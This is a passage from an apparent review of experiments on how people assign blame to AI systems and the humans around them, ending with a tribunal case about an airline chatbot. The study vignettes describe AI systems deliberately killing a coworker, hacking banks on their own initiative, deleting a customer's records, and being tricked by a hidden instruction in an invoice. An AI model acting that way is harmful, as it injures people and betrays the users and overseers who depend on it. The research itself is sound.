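Participants' blame for the AI rose from 47 to 74 when it chose the crime instead of following an instruction. This suggests that they saw the AI as an actor to some degree, even though they blamed it at least 20 points less than the human in every role.

The same change raised the human's blame by only 7 points. This may be partly because the human's rating was already near the top of the scale. People also assume that a human can refuse an order, so they see obeying as a choice. They seem less sure that an AI can refuse, so they blame it heavily only when the story shows it choosing.

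An older experiment on cars produced the same pattern. According to Dawtry and Callan, Li and colleagues found in 2016 that people blamed a self-driving car for an accident more than they blamed an ordinary car, but less than they blamed the ordinary car's driver.

None of these experiments tests the further prediction that a heroic record won't protect an AI from blame, because Jarvis, Dr. A.I. and the hacking AI have no record of good deeds before the harm occurs. Researchers could test it by telling only half of the participants about the archive agent's earlier success against fraud.

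## Is an AI blamed less when it is seen as able to suffer?

Moral typecasting also predicts that people will blame an AI less when they see it as a moral patient, as they seemed to do with the car thief who was sensitive to pain. But in the most relevant result on AI, people who credited a robot with more feeling blamed it more. That result is a correlation, and nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether seeing an AI as able to suffer changes how much people blame it.

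### The robot that killed Lucy

*Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, 2022) reports three experiments about George, a factory robot that welds plates onto truck bumpers, and Lucy, who maintains it. In the first experiment, with 276 participants, George crushes Lucy's head. One group read that George had learned it could work faster without her and killed her intentionally. Another read that George had malfunctioned and failed to recognise her, and the third group was given no reason. In the second experiment, with 186 participants, George only cuts Lucy's finger. In the third, with 151 participants, nobody is hurt, but George stops following Lucy's commands and the company loses about 20% of its profit for the quarter.

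Participants rated how much the robot deserved blame, condemnation and punishment, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one blame score. Participants also rated the robot's agency and experience. All the scales run from 1 to 7.

| Harm | Version | Blame for the robot | Perceived agency | Perceived experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Intentional | 4.35 | 5.53 | 2.65 |
| Death | Accidental | 2.93 | 4.76 | 1.82 |
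| Cut finger | Intentional | 4.30 | 5.49 | 2.82 |
| Cut finger | Accidental | 2.00 | 4.99 | 1.94 |
| Lost profit | Intentional | 3.57 | 5.75 | 2.36 |
| Lost profit | Accidental | 2.37 | 5.42 | 2.11 |

When George hurt Lucy on purpose, participants blamed it more and credited it with more agency and experience. In the mediation analysis, only experience accounted for any of the extra blame. In the first experiment, the part of the effect explained by experience was 0.09 on a logarithmic version of the blame scale (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14), while the part explained by agency was −0.01, with an interval that included zero. The second experiment showed the same pattern, although the published estimate for experience, 0.70, lies outside its interval of 0.06 to 0.15 and must be a misprint.

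Typecasting predicts the reverse, since a robot that can feel should look more like a patient and so be blamed less. But the analysis doesn't show that perceived feeling causes blame. As in Dawtry and Callan's first two studies, participants gave both ratings after reading about the harm, so some may have credited George with feelings because they already blamed it. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba acknowledge this possibility.

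A general attitude towards machines could also produce the correlation. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), researchers tried to change how autonomous an AI seemed and failed, so they turned to participants' written reasons. The most important factor was whether participants thought a machine could be blamed at all. Someone who regards George as equipment will give it the lowest rating for embarrassment, anger and blame, while someone who accepts the story as told will give higher ratings for all three. In a sample that includes both kinds of people, ratings of feeling and blame would rise together even if neither affected the other.

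This would also explain why agency made no difference. The four agency questions were about remembering, recognising people, reasoning and communicating, and participants had just read that George recognises faces and learns from its surroundings. Even people who see George as equipment can agree that it does these things. None of the questions covered self-control or planning, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that people blamed a military robot more when it was more sophisticated.

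The experience questions are a bigger problem for anyone interested in suffering, because none mentioned pain. They asked about consciousness, personality and five feelings: anger, pleasure, happiness, embarrassment and calm. A robot that kills a colleague for getting in its way may well seem angry, and may seem to have a personality, without seeming any more like a potential victim.

In the third experiment, intent raised blame by 1.2 points although neither agency nor experience changed significantly. So people can blame a machine more without seeing it as more able to feel, as they did when Dawtry and Callan called a machine an "autonomous robot". Sullivan and Fosso Wamba suggest that people see a mind in an AI when it threatens a human but not when it only costs a company money. That may be right, but Malle and colleagues' path model offers a simpler explanation for the extra blame in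 all three experiments, which is that people blame intentional harm more than accidents.

### Robots that show emotion

A better test of whether apparent feeling affects blame is to vary how emotional the machine seems. *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) did this with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot tells participants that it once had to decide whether to divert a runaway trolley, and that diverting it would have killed one person and saved four. It did nothing, and it admits that this was wrong. In one version the robot shows emotion as it tells the story, and in the other it doesn't.

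In two online studies, the first with 108 Americans, people's willingness to punish the robot was linked more strongly to seeing it as unable to feel emotion than to seeing it as having agency. This is the opposite of the result for George and is what typecasting would predict. But a robot that confesses with emotion also sounds sorry, and people are often more lenient toward wrongdoers who show remorse. The effect was also stronger for punishment than for blame. In a third study, participants who met a robot in the laboratory were unwilling to blame or punish it at all.

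Kneer and Stuart's potato-farming robot is a useful comparison because it didn't apologise. When the robot already understood pollution and human minds, giving it something like emotions did not reliably change how much people blamed it. Neither study supports the idea that people blame a machine more because it has feelings.

### Does feeling come at the expense of agency?

According to typecasting, people blame patients less because they see them as less capable of acting. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* tested this intermediate step for AI in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people. The experiments used Corion, an imaginary office assistant described as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither.

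In the descriptions, the sentient Corion feels "intense pleasure" when a cool breeze enters the room. The autonomous Corion switches itself on and decides to stop doing calculations and read about wind instead. Participants then rated Corion's sentience and autonomy, each from 0 to 100.

Raising Corion's perceived sentience also raised its perceived autonomy, and vice versa, which is the opposite of what would happen if people had only a fixed amount of mind to attribute to it. The first two experiments each varied one capacity and left the other unmentioned, while the last two specified both. The effects below are in Cohen's d, and those in the last two rows are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

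| Experiments | Effect of sentience on perceived autonomy | Effect of autonomy on perceived sentience |
|---|---|---|
| First two, one capacity described | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Third, both described | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Fourth, both described | 0.43 | 0.24 |

In the experiment that gave information only about sentience, describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points. Much of this was probably guesswork, since participants had no other information about what Corion could do and the effect was far smaller when the description also covered autonomy. The sentient Corion also had "unlimited sensing capacities", while the other version could sense nothing, and something that can perceive its surroundings is better able to act by itself. Even so, none of the four experiments found the trade-off. On the rotated graph, learning that an AI can feel raised m, the overall amount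 of mind.

Autonomy also made participants more supportive of treating AIs well (d = 0.44 in the first experiment), whereas typecasting implies that people should feel less concern for an entity that looks more like an actor.

A defender of typecasting could fairly reply that switching oneself on has nothing to do with right and wrong, and neither did booking flights in Gray and Wegner's experiment. The Corion experiments therefore count more against the idea that people see less agency in a mind when they see more feeling in it than against typecasting itself. But if people credit a feeling AI with more self-control, then under the path model they have a reason to blame it more.

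The experiments came close to testing this, but the researchers analysed no questions about how much blame or responsibility Corion deserved. Before giving any ratings, every participant read that Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime while its colleagues stop working. The researchers then asked about Corion's mind, how people should treat AIs, how threatening AI is and whether governments should ban advanced forms of it.

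### Sparing an AI that probably can't suffer

What people say about an AI's feelings may also not reliably show whether they treat it as a moral patient. *Moral Concern for AI* describes the AI Harm Game, in which 498 Americans played three rounds with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In each round they could earn a small bonus by harming the AI, which then vividly simulated suffering. If they refrained, it thanked them.

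Participants generally doubted that AIs can suffer, yet on average they harmed the AI in only 1.4 of the three rounds, so they gave up the money slightly more often than they took it. They also became less willing to harm the AI in later rounds. Women and older people were more reluctant to harm it, while people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing.

This suggests that people can treat an AI in some of the ways they treat moral patients without believing that it feels pain. But participants may also have wanted to avoid reading a distressing message or to look kind to the researchers, and the bonus was small enough for either motive to outweigh it.

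The game doesn't show whether people would blame GPT-4o less, because GPT-4o hadn't done anything wrong. Someone who hesitates to hurt an AI for a few cents might still blame it severely for deleting a boat-repair yard's records. But the game does point to a possible measurement problem. If typecasting depends on how people respond to an AI and not on what they believe about it, a study that measures only whether people think the AI can feel could miss the effect.

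### When somebody mistreated the AI earlier

People can easily imagine a robot as a victim of mistreatment. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, asked 442 Americans for stories about humans treating robots well or badly. The stories included damage to robots' bodies and interference with the information inside them. Banks used typecasting as a starting point for interpreting the stories but did not test it, and the study did not measure blame.

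The closest thing to a test is an experiment with film clips. A video studio had filmed a group of men tormenting a performer, then replaced the performer with a computer-generated robot, so the movements were the same in both versions. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed 59 people the human version and 68 the robot version. Everyone watched 14 clips of abuse, then two in which the victim fights back, first by snatching a hockey stick and throwing it away, then by hitting and kicking the men. Participants rated each action on a seven-step scale from "forbidden" to "required".

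Participants judged the abuse of a human and of a robot about equally unacceptable. But they judged the robot more harshly than the human for fighting back, mainly because they saw its response as more abusive. The researchers had expected no difference. So people can condemn the mistreatment of a robot and still excuse its retaliation less than they would excuse a person's.

This may have more to do with self-defence than with victimhood in general. A person who hits back is protecting himself from pain, and a robot that feels no pain has less to protect. The archive agent couldn't claim self-defence even if it felt pain, because deleting a customer's files wouldn't protect it from abusive staff.

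The experiment also can't show whether abuse reduces blame. Every participant saw the abuse first, so nobody judged the same kicks from a robot that hadn't been abused. Participants might have been more lenient toward the robot because of the abuse, but less so than toward the human. They also rated the action itself, and people can think an action is wrong without blaming whoever did it.

### When somebody misused the AI in the incident

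The evidence on misuse is better, but it is not about suffering. In Carro and Lagnado's hacking stories, participants blamed an AI much less when it hacked banks on its user's orders than when it decided to hack them itself.

Participants rated the AI's causal role lower when it obeyed (62) than when it chose the hacking (80), though this drop was smaller than the drop in blame. They also thought the obedient AI was less able to foresee the harm (52 compared with 69). This is odd, since an AI explicitly told to hack bank accounts has at least as much reason to expect losses as one that thinks of the idea itself. Participants may have pictured the obedient AI as a simpler machine, or they may have adjusted their view of what it could foresee to fit the blame they had already given the user.

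An AI that obeys a criminal is more like an accomplice than a victim, because nobody has deceived it. An archive agent tricked by a hidden line in an invoice should get less blame, unless observers think a competent agent would have spotted the trick.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether people blame an AI differently for harming a third party if someone had first abused, deliberately mistrained or tricked it.

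### Why feeling might not protect a machine

If the positive link between feeling and blame for George is real, typecasting might hold for people but fail for things whose minds are in doubt. Nobody doubted that the car thief had a mind, but learning that a robot feels pain bears on whether it has a mind that can be blamed. If this is right, feeling should raise blame only until people accept that the machine has a mind. After that, greater sensitivity should lower blame, as it did for the thief.

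Alternatively, any sign of mind might make people blame an AI more. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba cite the philosopher Himma's argument that it makes no sense to praise or censure something without conscious experience, however sophisticated its computations. Praise and punishment are supposed to produce states such as pride, shame and hurt. If ordinary people think the same way, the more a machine seems to feel, the more reason they have to blame it, and extra feeling never reduces the blame.

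The two accounts therefore imply different results for a machine that everyone agrees has a mind. The potato robot with quasi-emotions is the closest example so far, and its blame did not reliably change, which counts somewhat against the second account. But the first account relies on the unreplicated finding that sensitivity to pain protects humans from blame.

Perceived feeling may have little effect on blame for anyone, and the correlation for George may come from people's general attitudes towards machines. This explanation fits the evidence at least as well as either of the other two.

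### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test could use the archive incident and nine versions of the story, with each participant reading one.

| Who deletes the files | What readers learn about its feelings | What else happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | It cannot feel pain | Nothing, earlier abuse, or a hidden instruction (three versions) |
| AI agent | It can feel pain | Nothing, earlier abuse, or a hidden instruction (three versions) |
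| AI agent | It is unusually sensitive to pain | Nothing |
| Human archivist | She has ordinary sensitivity to pain | Nothing |
| Human archivist | She is unusually sensitive to pain | Nothing |

Every version of the AI would need to be described as equally skilled at planning and checking its work, so that the ability to feel doesn't come with extra competence, as it did for Corion. The abuse should come from strangers at a previous company, so that participants don't blame the storage company for it.

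Participants would rate the blame each party deserves on separate scales from 0 to 100. They would then answer questions about whether anyone had wronged the agent, whether they felt sorry for it, whether it could have avoided the harm, and how much agency and experience it has. These questions can safely come last because random assignment has already determined who reads about an agent that feels.

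The study would have to be large. If the car-thief effect is really about half its published size, the researchers should plan for a Cohen's d of 0.2. Blame ratings in Carro and Lagnado's first study had a standard deviation of about 24, so this would be a difference of roughly 5 points out of 100. Rearranging the earlier formula for two groups gives the number needed in each:

n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 392

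Nine groups of 392 come to 3,528 people, not many more than took part in the Corion experiments. Comparing the effect of extra sensitivity on the AI's blame with its effect on the archivist's involves four groups and twice the sampling variance, so the number of people needed per group becomes n = 4 × (2.8 / d)². If sensitivity lowers the archivist's blame by 0.2 and raises the AI's by 0.2, the two effects differ by 0.4 and each group needs 196 people. If it lowers the archivist's blame by 0.2 and leaves the AI's unchanged, the effects differ by only 0.2 and each group needs 784.

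If people blame the sensitive archivist and the sensitive AI less, that would be strong evidence for typecasting, even if they blame an AI that can feel some pain more than one that feels none. If they blame the AI more as its sensitivity rises but blame the archivist less, then any sign of mind makes people blame a machine more. And if sensitivity makes no difference even for the archivist, the problem is with the original theory, not its extension to machines.

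## When the AI takes blame, do developers, deployers and users escape it?

Moral typecasting theory predicts that people will blame the humans around an AI less if they see it as an actor, and more if they see it as able to suffer. Researchers have collected a fair amount of evidence on the first prediction and hardly any on the second.

Users sometimes get less blame when an AI helps cause the harm, but developers seldom do. A study's findings depend largely on whether it makes participants divide a fixed total of blame, what each party did, and whether participants think an AI can deserve blame at all.

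### One opinion, two measurements

Suppose an observer rates the level of blame for a developer, a deployer and a user on separate scales from 0 to 100, and gives them 70, 50 and 20. The ratings add up to 140, so the developer's share is 70/140, or 50%. The observer then decides that the AI is also at fault and gives it 60, without changing the other ratings. The total is now 200, and the developer's share is 35%.

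| Party | Level of blame | Share without the AI | Share with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 70 | 50% | 35% |
| Deployer | 50 | 36% | 25% |
| User | 20 | 14% | 10% |
| AI | 60 | – | 30% |

The developer's share of the blame has fallen by 15 points, although the observer blames it exactly as much as before. The share would have fallen even if the observer blamed the developer more. At a blame level of 80, for example, the developer's share would be 38%.

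If the humans' levels add up to T and the AI gets a, then for each human party:

new share = old share × T / (T + a)

In the example, T / (T + a) is 0.7, so every human party keeps 70% of its old share. This gives a rough way to check studies that measure shares. If the AI's blame only dilutes everyone else's, all the human parties should lose the same proportion of their shares. If one loses much more than the others, people have probably changed their minds about how much that party is to blame.

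A smaller share of the blame helps a defendant who has to pay that share of the damages, whatever the jury thinks of the defendant. But typecasting is a claim about how people see the humans involved, and a smaller share doesn't show that anyone sees them differently.

### When people divide 100 points

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) provides the main evidence that companies escape blame. Joo ran three studies in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and two of them measured shares of blame.

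In the first study, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. On average, they assigned 40% of the responsibility to the AI's programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI.

People who saw more mind in the AI gave it a larger share of the blame. Each extra point of perceived mind, on a scale from 1 to 7, was associated with 3.8 more percentage points for the AI and 3.0 fewer for the company. The programmer's and the government's shares didn't change significantly.

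If the blame that shifted to the AI had come from the humans in proportion to their shares, the company would have lost only about 1.4 points, since it held 35 of the 92 points that went to humans. The 95% confidence interval for its loss is 1.6 to 4.3 points, so it seems to have lost a little more than its proportional share. But this is a correlation, and people who readily see a mind in software may also be more forgiving of technology companies.

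In Joo's third study, an experiment with 101 people, participants read about a video platform whose AI showed violent cartoons to a three-year-old. Half read about an unnamed AI, and the others read about one called Tony, which was described as having "situational awareness", making intentional decisions and liking to play the guitar. In both versions, the company had planned and funded the AI, a programmer had built it, and a management team shared the final decisions about which videos were safe.

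| Party | Share, unnamed AI | Share, Tony | Share expected from dilution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8 | 10.2 | – |
| AI management team | 31.0 | 30.1 | 29.6 |
| Programmer | 22.5 | 25.4 | 21.5 |
| Company | 29.5 | 23.2 | 28.1 |
| Government | 11.2 | 11.1 | 10.6 |

The company's share of the blame fell by 6.3 points, more than the AI's rose, and the programmer's share also went up. Joo suggests that people can separate a company from what an AI does because companies are large and opaque, while a programmer's part is too specific to explain away. If that's right, a human-like AI could shift blame away from a company and partly onto its own staff.

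The result is fragile, though. Joo used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. The p-values were 0.04 for the AI's gain in blame and 0.045 for the company's loss. In ordinary two-sided tests both would be about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Joo had also predicted that some human party would lose blame but not which one, so there were four chances of finding a fall. The estimate of the company's loss is also too imprecise to rule out the 1.4 points that dilution would produce.

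### When people rate each party separately

Joo's second study asked 163 people to rate each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7. In one story, an AI put high-status people first in line for vaccines, and in another, an AI hid important news. One version described the AI as a tall 30-year-old man called Tay who liked hiking and had a dog, while the other left out this description.

The AI's blame rating was 3.03 with the human-like description and 2.36 without it. No human party got less blame with the description. The programmer's rating was 6.13 with it and 5.78 without it, the company's 6.04 and 5.63, and the government's 5.23 and 5.02. These increases aren't statistically significant, but any fall would probably be small. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the company's rating runs from a drop of 0.04 to a rise of 0.83.

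If the same answers are put on a scale that starts at zero, the company's average rating is 31.3% of the total for the plain AI and 30.7% for Tay. So the company's share of the blame would have fallen slightly even though its level of blame rose. Joo suggests that separate scales made it harder for participants to distinguish the parties' roles. But participants may not have blamed the company any less, in which case the fixed total in the other two studies would explain most of the apparent drop in its blame.

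Other studies that measured levels also found little sign of humans escaping when an AI looked more like an actor:

- In the experiments on George, the factory robot, participants blamed the developers most and the robot least. When George killed Lucy on purpose instead of by accident, blame for the robot rose, but blame for the developers and the company didn't change significantly. When he only cut her finger or cost the company money, acting on purpose raised blame for all three.
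- In the experiment on the ABTAC military robot, participants blamed the people responsible for its safe operation about equally whether the robot was basic or sophisticated.
- The company behind Dr. A.I. got about the same rating whether the story worded the AI as an agent or as an instrument.

Any of these studies could have missed a small drop in the blame placed on the humans involved. But a robot that kills a colleague because she slows it down is about as clear an actor as an AI can be, and people still didn't see its makers as less responsible.

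### People who blame the machine also blame its developer

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) gives more detail. Its 1,153 participants read about an AI that rejects a job applicant or gives a hospital patient too low a priority. They rated the AI, its developer and the organisation using it on separate scales from 0 to 6. The paper calls that organisation the user, but "deployer" is the better word here because the organisation has the same role as the storage company in the archive incident.

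The researchers sorted participants' written reasons for their ratings of the AI into four categories, which could overlap. They then estimated how each kind of reason related to blame for the three parties.

| Reason given | Participants | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer | Blame for the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is to blame, or made the decision | 417 | +1.77 | +0.33 | −0.04 |
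| Nobody can blame a machine | 174 | −1.36 | −0.29 | +0.02 |
| The AI only does what people programmed it to do | 443 | −1.02 | +0.51 | +0.13 |
| Somebody should have been overseeing it | 194 | +0.10 | −0.36 | +0.45 |

People who held the AI itself responsible also blamed its developer slightly more, and they did not blame the deployer any less. The researchers suggest that some people may see the AI and its developer as more or less the same thing, while others may blame the developer as they would blame a supervisor for a subordinate's actions.

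The people who said that the AI only follows its programming showed the opposite pattern: they blamed the AI less and the developer more. So blame for an AI doesn't always rise and fall with blame for its developer. Excusing the AI because of its programming implies that the programmer is responsible, whereas people who excuse it because it is a machine may feel that nobody in particular is at fault.

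These are correlations, and the differences in blame for the developer are small. The reasons explained 44% of the variation in blame for the AI (together with the versions of the story), but only about 10% for the developer and 8% for the deployer. Whether people think a machine can be at fault therefore predicts how much they blame the AI much better than how much they blame the developer or deployer.

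The amount of blame an AI receives limits how much it can take away from humans. In Joo's first study, the AI held only 8% of the responsibility, so the humans' combined share could have fallen by at most 8 percentage points. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the AI that chose to hack banks got a blame rating of 74 out of 100, so much more blame could have shifted away from humans.

### An AI therapist and its developer

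In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (2025), Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado tested whether replacing a person with an AI changes how people judge everyone else involved. Their 298 participants read about a clinician who recommends a mental health service to a struggling patient. The patient uses the service and harms herself a few hours later. Depending on the version, the service is either a chatbot designed by the company's founder or a helpline worker trained by the founder. The versions also vary in whether the chatbot or worker helps the patient calm down, follows a script or responds without care.

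Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. They blamed the chatbot about as much as the human worker. But when the worker was uncaring, they blamed him far more than the trainer or the clinician. When the chatbot was uncaring, they blamed the chatbot, its developer and the clinician about equally.

Across all versions, participants also assigned more total blame in the chatbot story than in the worker story. Because the chatbot and the worker got similar ratings, most of the extra blame probably fell on the developer and the clinician. Someone who replaces a worker with an AI may therefore get more blame for the same bad service rather than less, even when people blame the AI as much as they would have blamed the worker.

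One reason may be that a developer who designs a chatbot controls what it says more closely than a trainer controls what an employee says. When the chatbot was scripted or uncaring, participants thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm than the chatbot was, but they thought the uncaring worker was better able to foresee it than his trainer. Some participants also refused to blame software. One wrote that because the chatbot was a program without feelings, "it cannot carry ANY culpability".

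When participants explained their ratings, 24% of the comments mentioned the patient's own action if the therapist had been caring, compared with 4% if it had been uncaring. Qiao and colleagues didn't ask participants to rate the patient's blame because of the subject matter. But the comments suggest that people consider the injured person's role when nobody else has done anything obviously wrong, which can be explained without typecasting.

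The experiment shows that the total amount of blame isn't fixed when people rate each party separately. But it compares an AI with a person, so it doesn't show what happens when the same AI looks more or less like an actor.

### Does harm tie a creation more closely to its maker?

In the seven experiments on created agents, people more often saw a creation as its inventor's property when it had done harm, which suggests another reason why makers might not escape blame. In most of the experiments, an inventor called Eliza builds a creature called Krugon from human body parts. While she is away, it either drowns somebody's dog or does something kind, such as saving the dog from drowning. When Krugon had done harm, participants also thought Eliza deserved blame, although they didn't think she had much control over it.

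In one experiment, participants rated their agreement with four statements about Eliza, one for each combination of whether she owned Krugon and whether she deserved blame. When Krugon had killed the dog, they agreed most with the statement that she owned Krugon and deserved blame. They could have blamed her without calling her the owner, so they didn't call her the owner just because they had no other way to express blame.

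Another experiment asked about her rights, such as whether a circus that displayed Krugon should share its profits with her. When the creature was harmful, participants gave her weaker rights over it, even though they were more inclined to say she owned it. People seem to associate owning a harmful creature more with responsibility for it than with a right to benefit from it.

Two of the results make this hard to apply to AI, though it would otherwise be bad news for a company that describes its AI as independent. Supplementary experiments found no such effect for robots. The researchers suggest that people may already regard robots as property, so causing harm would add little to the impression that someone owns them. And when Eliza had hoped that Krugon would be peaceful, participants mostly agreed that she owned it whether it killed the dog or saved it. That version is the closest to a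 company's situation, because companies usually intend their products to be useful.

Participants didn't rate how much blame Krugon deserved either, so the experiments can't show whether Eliza's blame would have changed if participants had blamed the creature more. The experiments also weaken the suggestion that deleting the boat-repair yard's files would make the archive agent look more like the AI firm's property. People probably regard the agent as somebody's property anyway.

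### Why users lose more blame than developers

The clearest drop in a human's blame is for a driver. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, described a car with an AI assistant that warns the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. In their main study, 746 people rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible for what happened, each on a scale from −100 to 100.

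When the car crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was active than if it was inactive, a drop of 14% of the scale's range. They rated the assistant 47 points more responsible when it was active, but they still held the driver much more responsible, by 68 points. When the driver avoided a crash, participants gave the assistant far more credit than they had given it blame for the crash, and they rated the assistant and the driver about equally responsible.

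Typecasting doesn't explain this very well. Participants described the assistant as a tool, and it made no difference whether the assistant spoke or only vibrated. They seem to have held the driver less responsible because something else took part in the driving, without thinking of the assistant as a moral agent.

To test whether the label "AI" mattered, Longin and colleagues gave the crash story to another 194 people, this time with a warning system that didn't use AI. The driver's responsibility rating was 17 points lower when this system was active (confidence interval 6 to 29), but the fall wasn't significant in their main statistical model (p = 0.156), and they report no shift in responsibility. The difference between this fall and the 28-point fall with AI could easily be chance, so an ordinary device may reduce the driver's perceived responsibility almost as much as AI does.

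In Carro and Lagnado's hacking stories, the user's blame was 87 when the user ordered the hacking. It fell to 50, and the AI's blame rose, when the user asked only for money and the AI chose the crime. But the user who asked only for money had also behaved much better. In the third version, where the AI set its own goal and the user never asked for money, the user's blame was still 49. Perhaps participants thought that anyone who runs such a powerful system should monitor it.

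In their experiment that split the AI into a language model and a tool, the lower blame for the user is harder to explain by what the user did. When the user asked only for money, the user's blame was 28 with the split AI, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. Each party had its own blame scale, so giving the other parties more blame didn't automatically lower the user's. If describing the AI's parts in more detail does reduce the user's blame, a technical account of an incident could also reduce it without claiming that the AI is a moral agent.

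The two versions came from separate studies with different participants, whose average ages were 45 and 38, which weakens that comparison. The fall also didn't appear when the user had ordered the hacking, so people seem to overlook the user only when the request was harmless.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports the most direct trade-off between blaming a human and blaming a machine. Across three studies, 628 people judged cases in which a human and a machine acted independently, in settings such as driving, medicine and the military. People put more blame on whichever had broken a norm. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

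If participants had to divide a fixed total of blame between the two parties, this result would be almost automatic, because giving more to one leaves less for the other. It is evidence that they changed their minds only if they rated each party separately. The pattern was also the same whether the culprit was a human or a machine. A careless human colleague would presumably have reduced the other party's blame just as much, so the result doesn't show that AI is a special scapegoat.

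Their different causal roles help explain why users and developers are judged differently. If a doctor and an AI both examine a scan and only the AI makes a mistake, the mistake isn't evidence against the doctor. It gives people another explanation for the harm, so they may blame the doctor less. But the mistake is also evidence that the AI's developer built or tested it badly, and a more serious mistake may make the developer look worse.

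A deployer can be in either position. A hospital that buys a well-tested system and supervises it properly is like the doctor. The storage company is more like the developer, because it changed how the agent worked by switching off the confirmation setting.

### How much control each person had

Blame can also move between humans while the AI's blame stays the same. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments with 780 people about a hospital patient who dies after Astra, an AI system, wrongly gives them low priority. Participants rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

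The first experiment varied how much control the nurse had. She either had to approve each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Astra's rating was effectively the same in all three versions. The ratings of the three human parties changed considerably when the nurse had no control, and the nurse's changed most. Ratings were almost the same whether she had to approve decisions or could only step in.

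The second experiment also varied the quality of the design. In some versions, the system reliably responded to the considerations that the people in charge thought important, and somebody understood its abilities and limits. In others, it failed these requirements. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the design was poor, but their ratings of the nurse and Astra did not change significantly. People can therefore hold a deployer more responsible without changing their view of the AI or the employee using it.

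McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024), found a similar shift in blame with self-driving cars and robot soldiers. People blamed someone who drove a car more than someone who used a self-driving one. As the driver or soldier became less involved in the harm, people put more blame on manufacturers and executives. The pattern held however the researchers measured blame, so it can't be just a result of dividing a fixed total of blame.

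When Carro and Lagnado added a negligent developer to the hacking story, the user's blame fell but the AI's hardly changed. The user's blame fell even though the new story also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. The comparison is again between separate studies, but it suggests that adding a human culprit can reduce the blame on other humans without much reducing the blame on the AI. A company may therefore escape less blame by faulting its AI agent than by pointing to a careless supplier.

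Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence of what people weigh when they assign blame. Their participants used an AI app to judge whether mushrooms were edible, then read about somebody who was poisoned because of the app's mistake. How much participants blamed each party depended on how far they thought it was obliged, and able, to prevent the poisoning. Malle and colleagues' path model uses the same two factors to explain blame for unintentional harm.

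The path model therefore predicts blame in the archive incident better than moral contrast does. If the storage company says that its agent "decided" to delete the files, people may blame the employee who typed "clear out the old stuff" less, because his request was harmless and he didn't choose the files. The announcement doesn't change the company's own duties, so it gives people little reason to blame the company less. The AI firm might get slightly more blame, because its product now has a reputation for bad decisions.

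If a survey asked people to divide 100 points of blame, developers, deployers and users could all get smaller shares than if nobody had mentioned the AI.

### Do people blame the humans more when the AI can suffer?

No published study seems to have changed only people's beliefs about what an AI can feel and then measured how much they blame the humans involved. Joo's experiments come closest, because the descriptions of Tay and Tony made the AIs seem more capable of feeling, but they also made the AIs seem more capable of planning and making decisions. Typecasting predicts that people will blame the humans more if the AI seems more able to feel, and less if it seems more able to plan and decide, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

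On separate scales, Tay's programmer and company got slightly more blame than those of the plain AI, which is consistent with the prediction about suffering. But both differences could be due to chance. Even if they are real, the reason may be that people disapprove of a company that gives a vaccine program human details such as a dog and a favourite film, or that they hold the company to a higher standard because its product sounds more advanced.

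The archive experiment proposed earlier could test the prediction without extra participants, by comparing ratings of the storage company between the versions where the agent can feel pain and those where it cannot.

They would have to word the question carefully. Participants who learn that the agent feels pain may blame the company more because they object to its making the agent sort files all day. Moral contrast predicts more blame for the harm done to the yard, not for a wrong done to the AI. Participants should therefore rate how much blame the company deserves for the loss of the records, and answer a separate question about how the company treated the agent.

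## What do these judgments change in company statements, courts and law?

An AI isn't a legal person, so a court can't give it part of the blame the way participants in an experiment can. The boat-repair yard can't sue the agent that deleted its records, and the agent has no money to pay for them. If a juror thinks the agent deserves 30% of the fault, that 30% has to go to the AI firm, the storage company, the employee or the yard. If it goes to the yard, its compensation shrinks.

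In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected an argument that would have treated a company's AI as a separate party. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, Jake Moffatt had booked an Air Canada flight after their grandmother's death. The airline's website chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, but staff later said that the airline's rules didn't permit this. Moffatt claimed the $880 difference.

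Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It answered that the chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*).

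The idea of a chatbot that answers for itself comes from the tribunal's summary of the airline's argument, and the airline may never have put it so boldly. The airline seems to have offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who designed it. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But its reasoning would be awkward for the storage company, which had promised to look after the yard's records and used the agent to do it.

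### Mock jurors who could blame the AI

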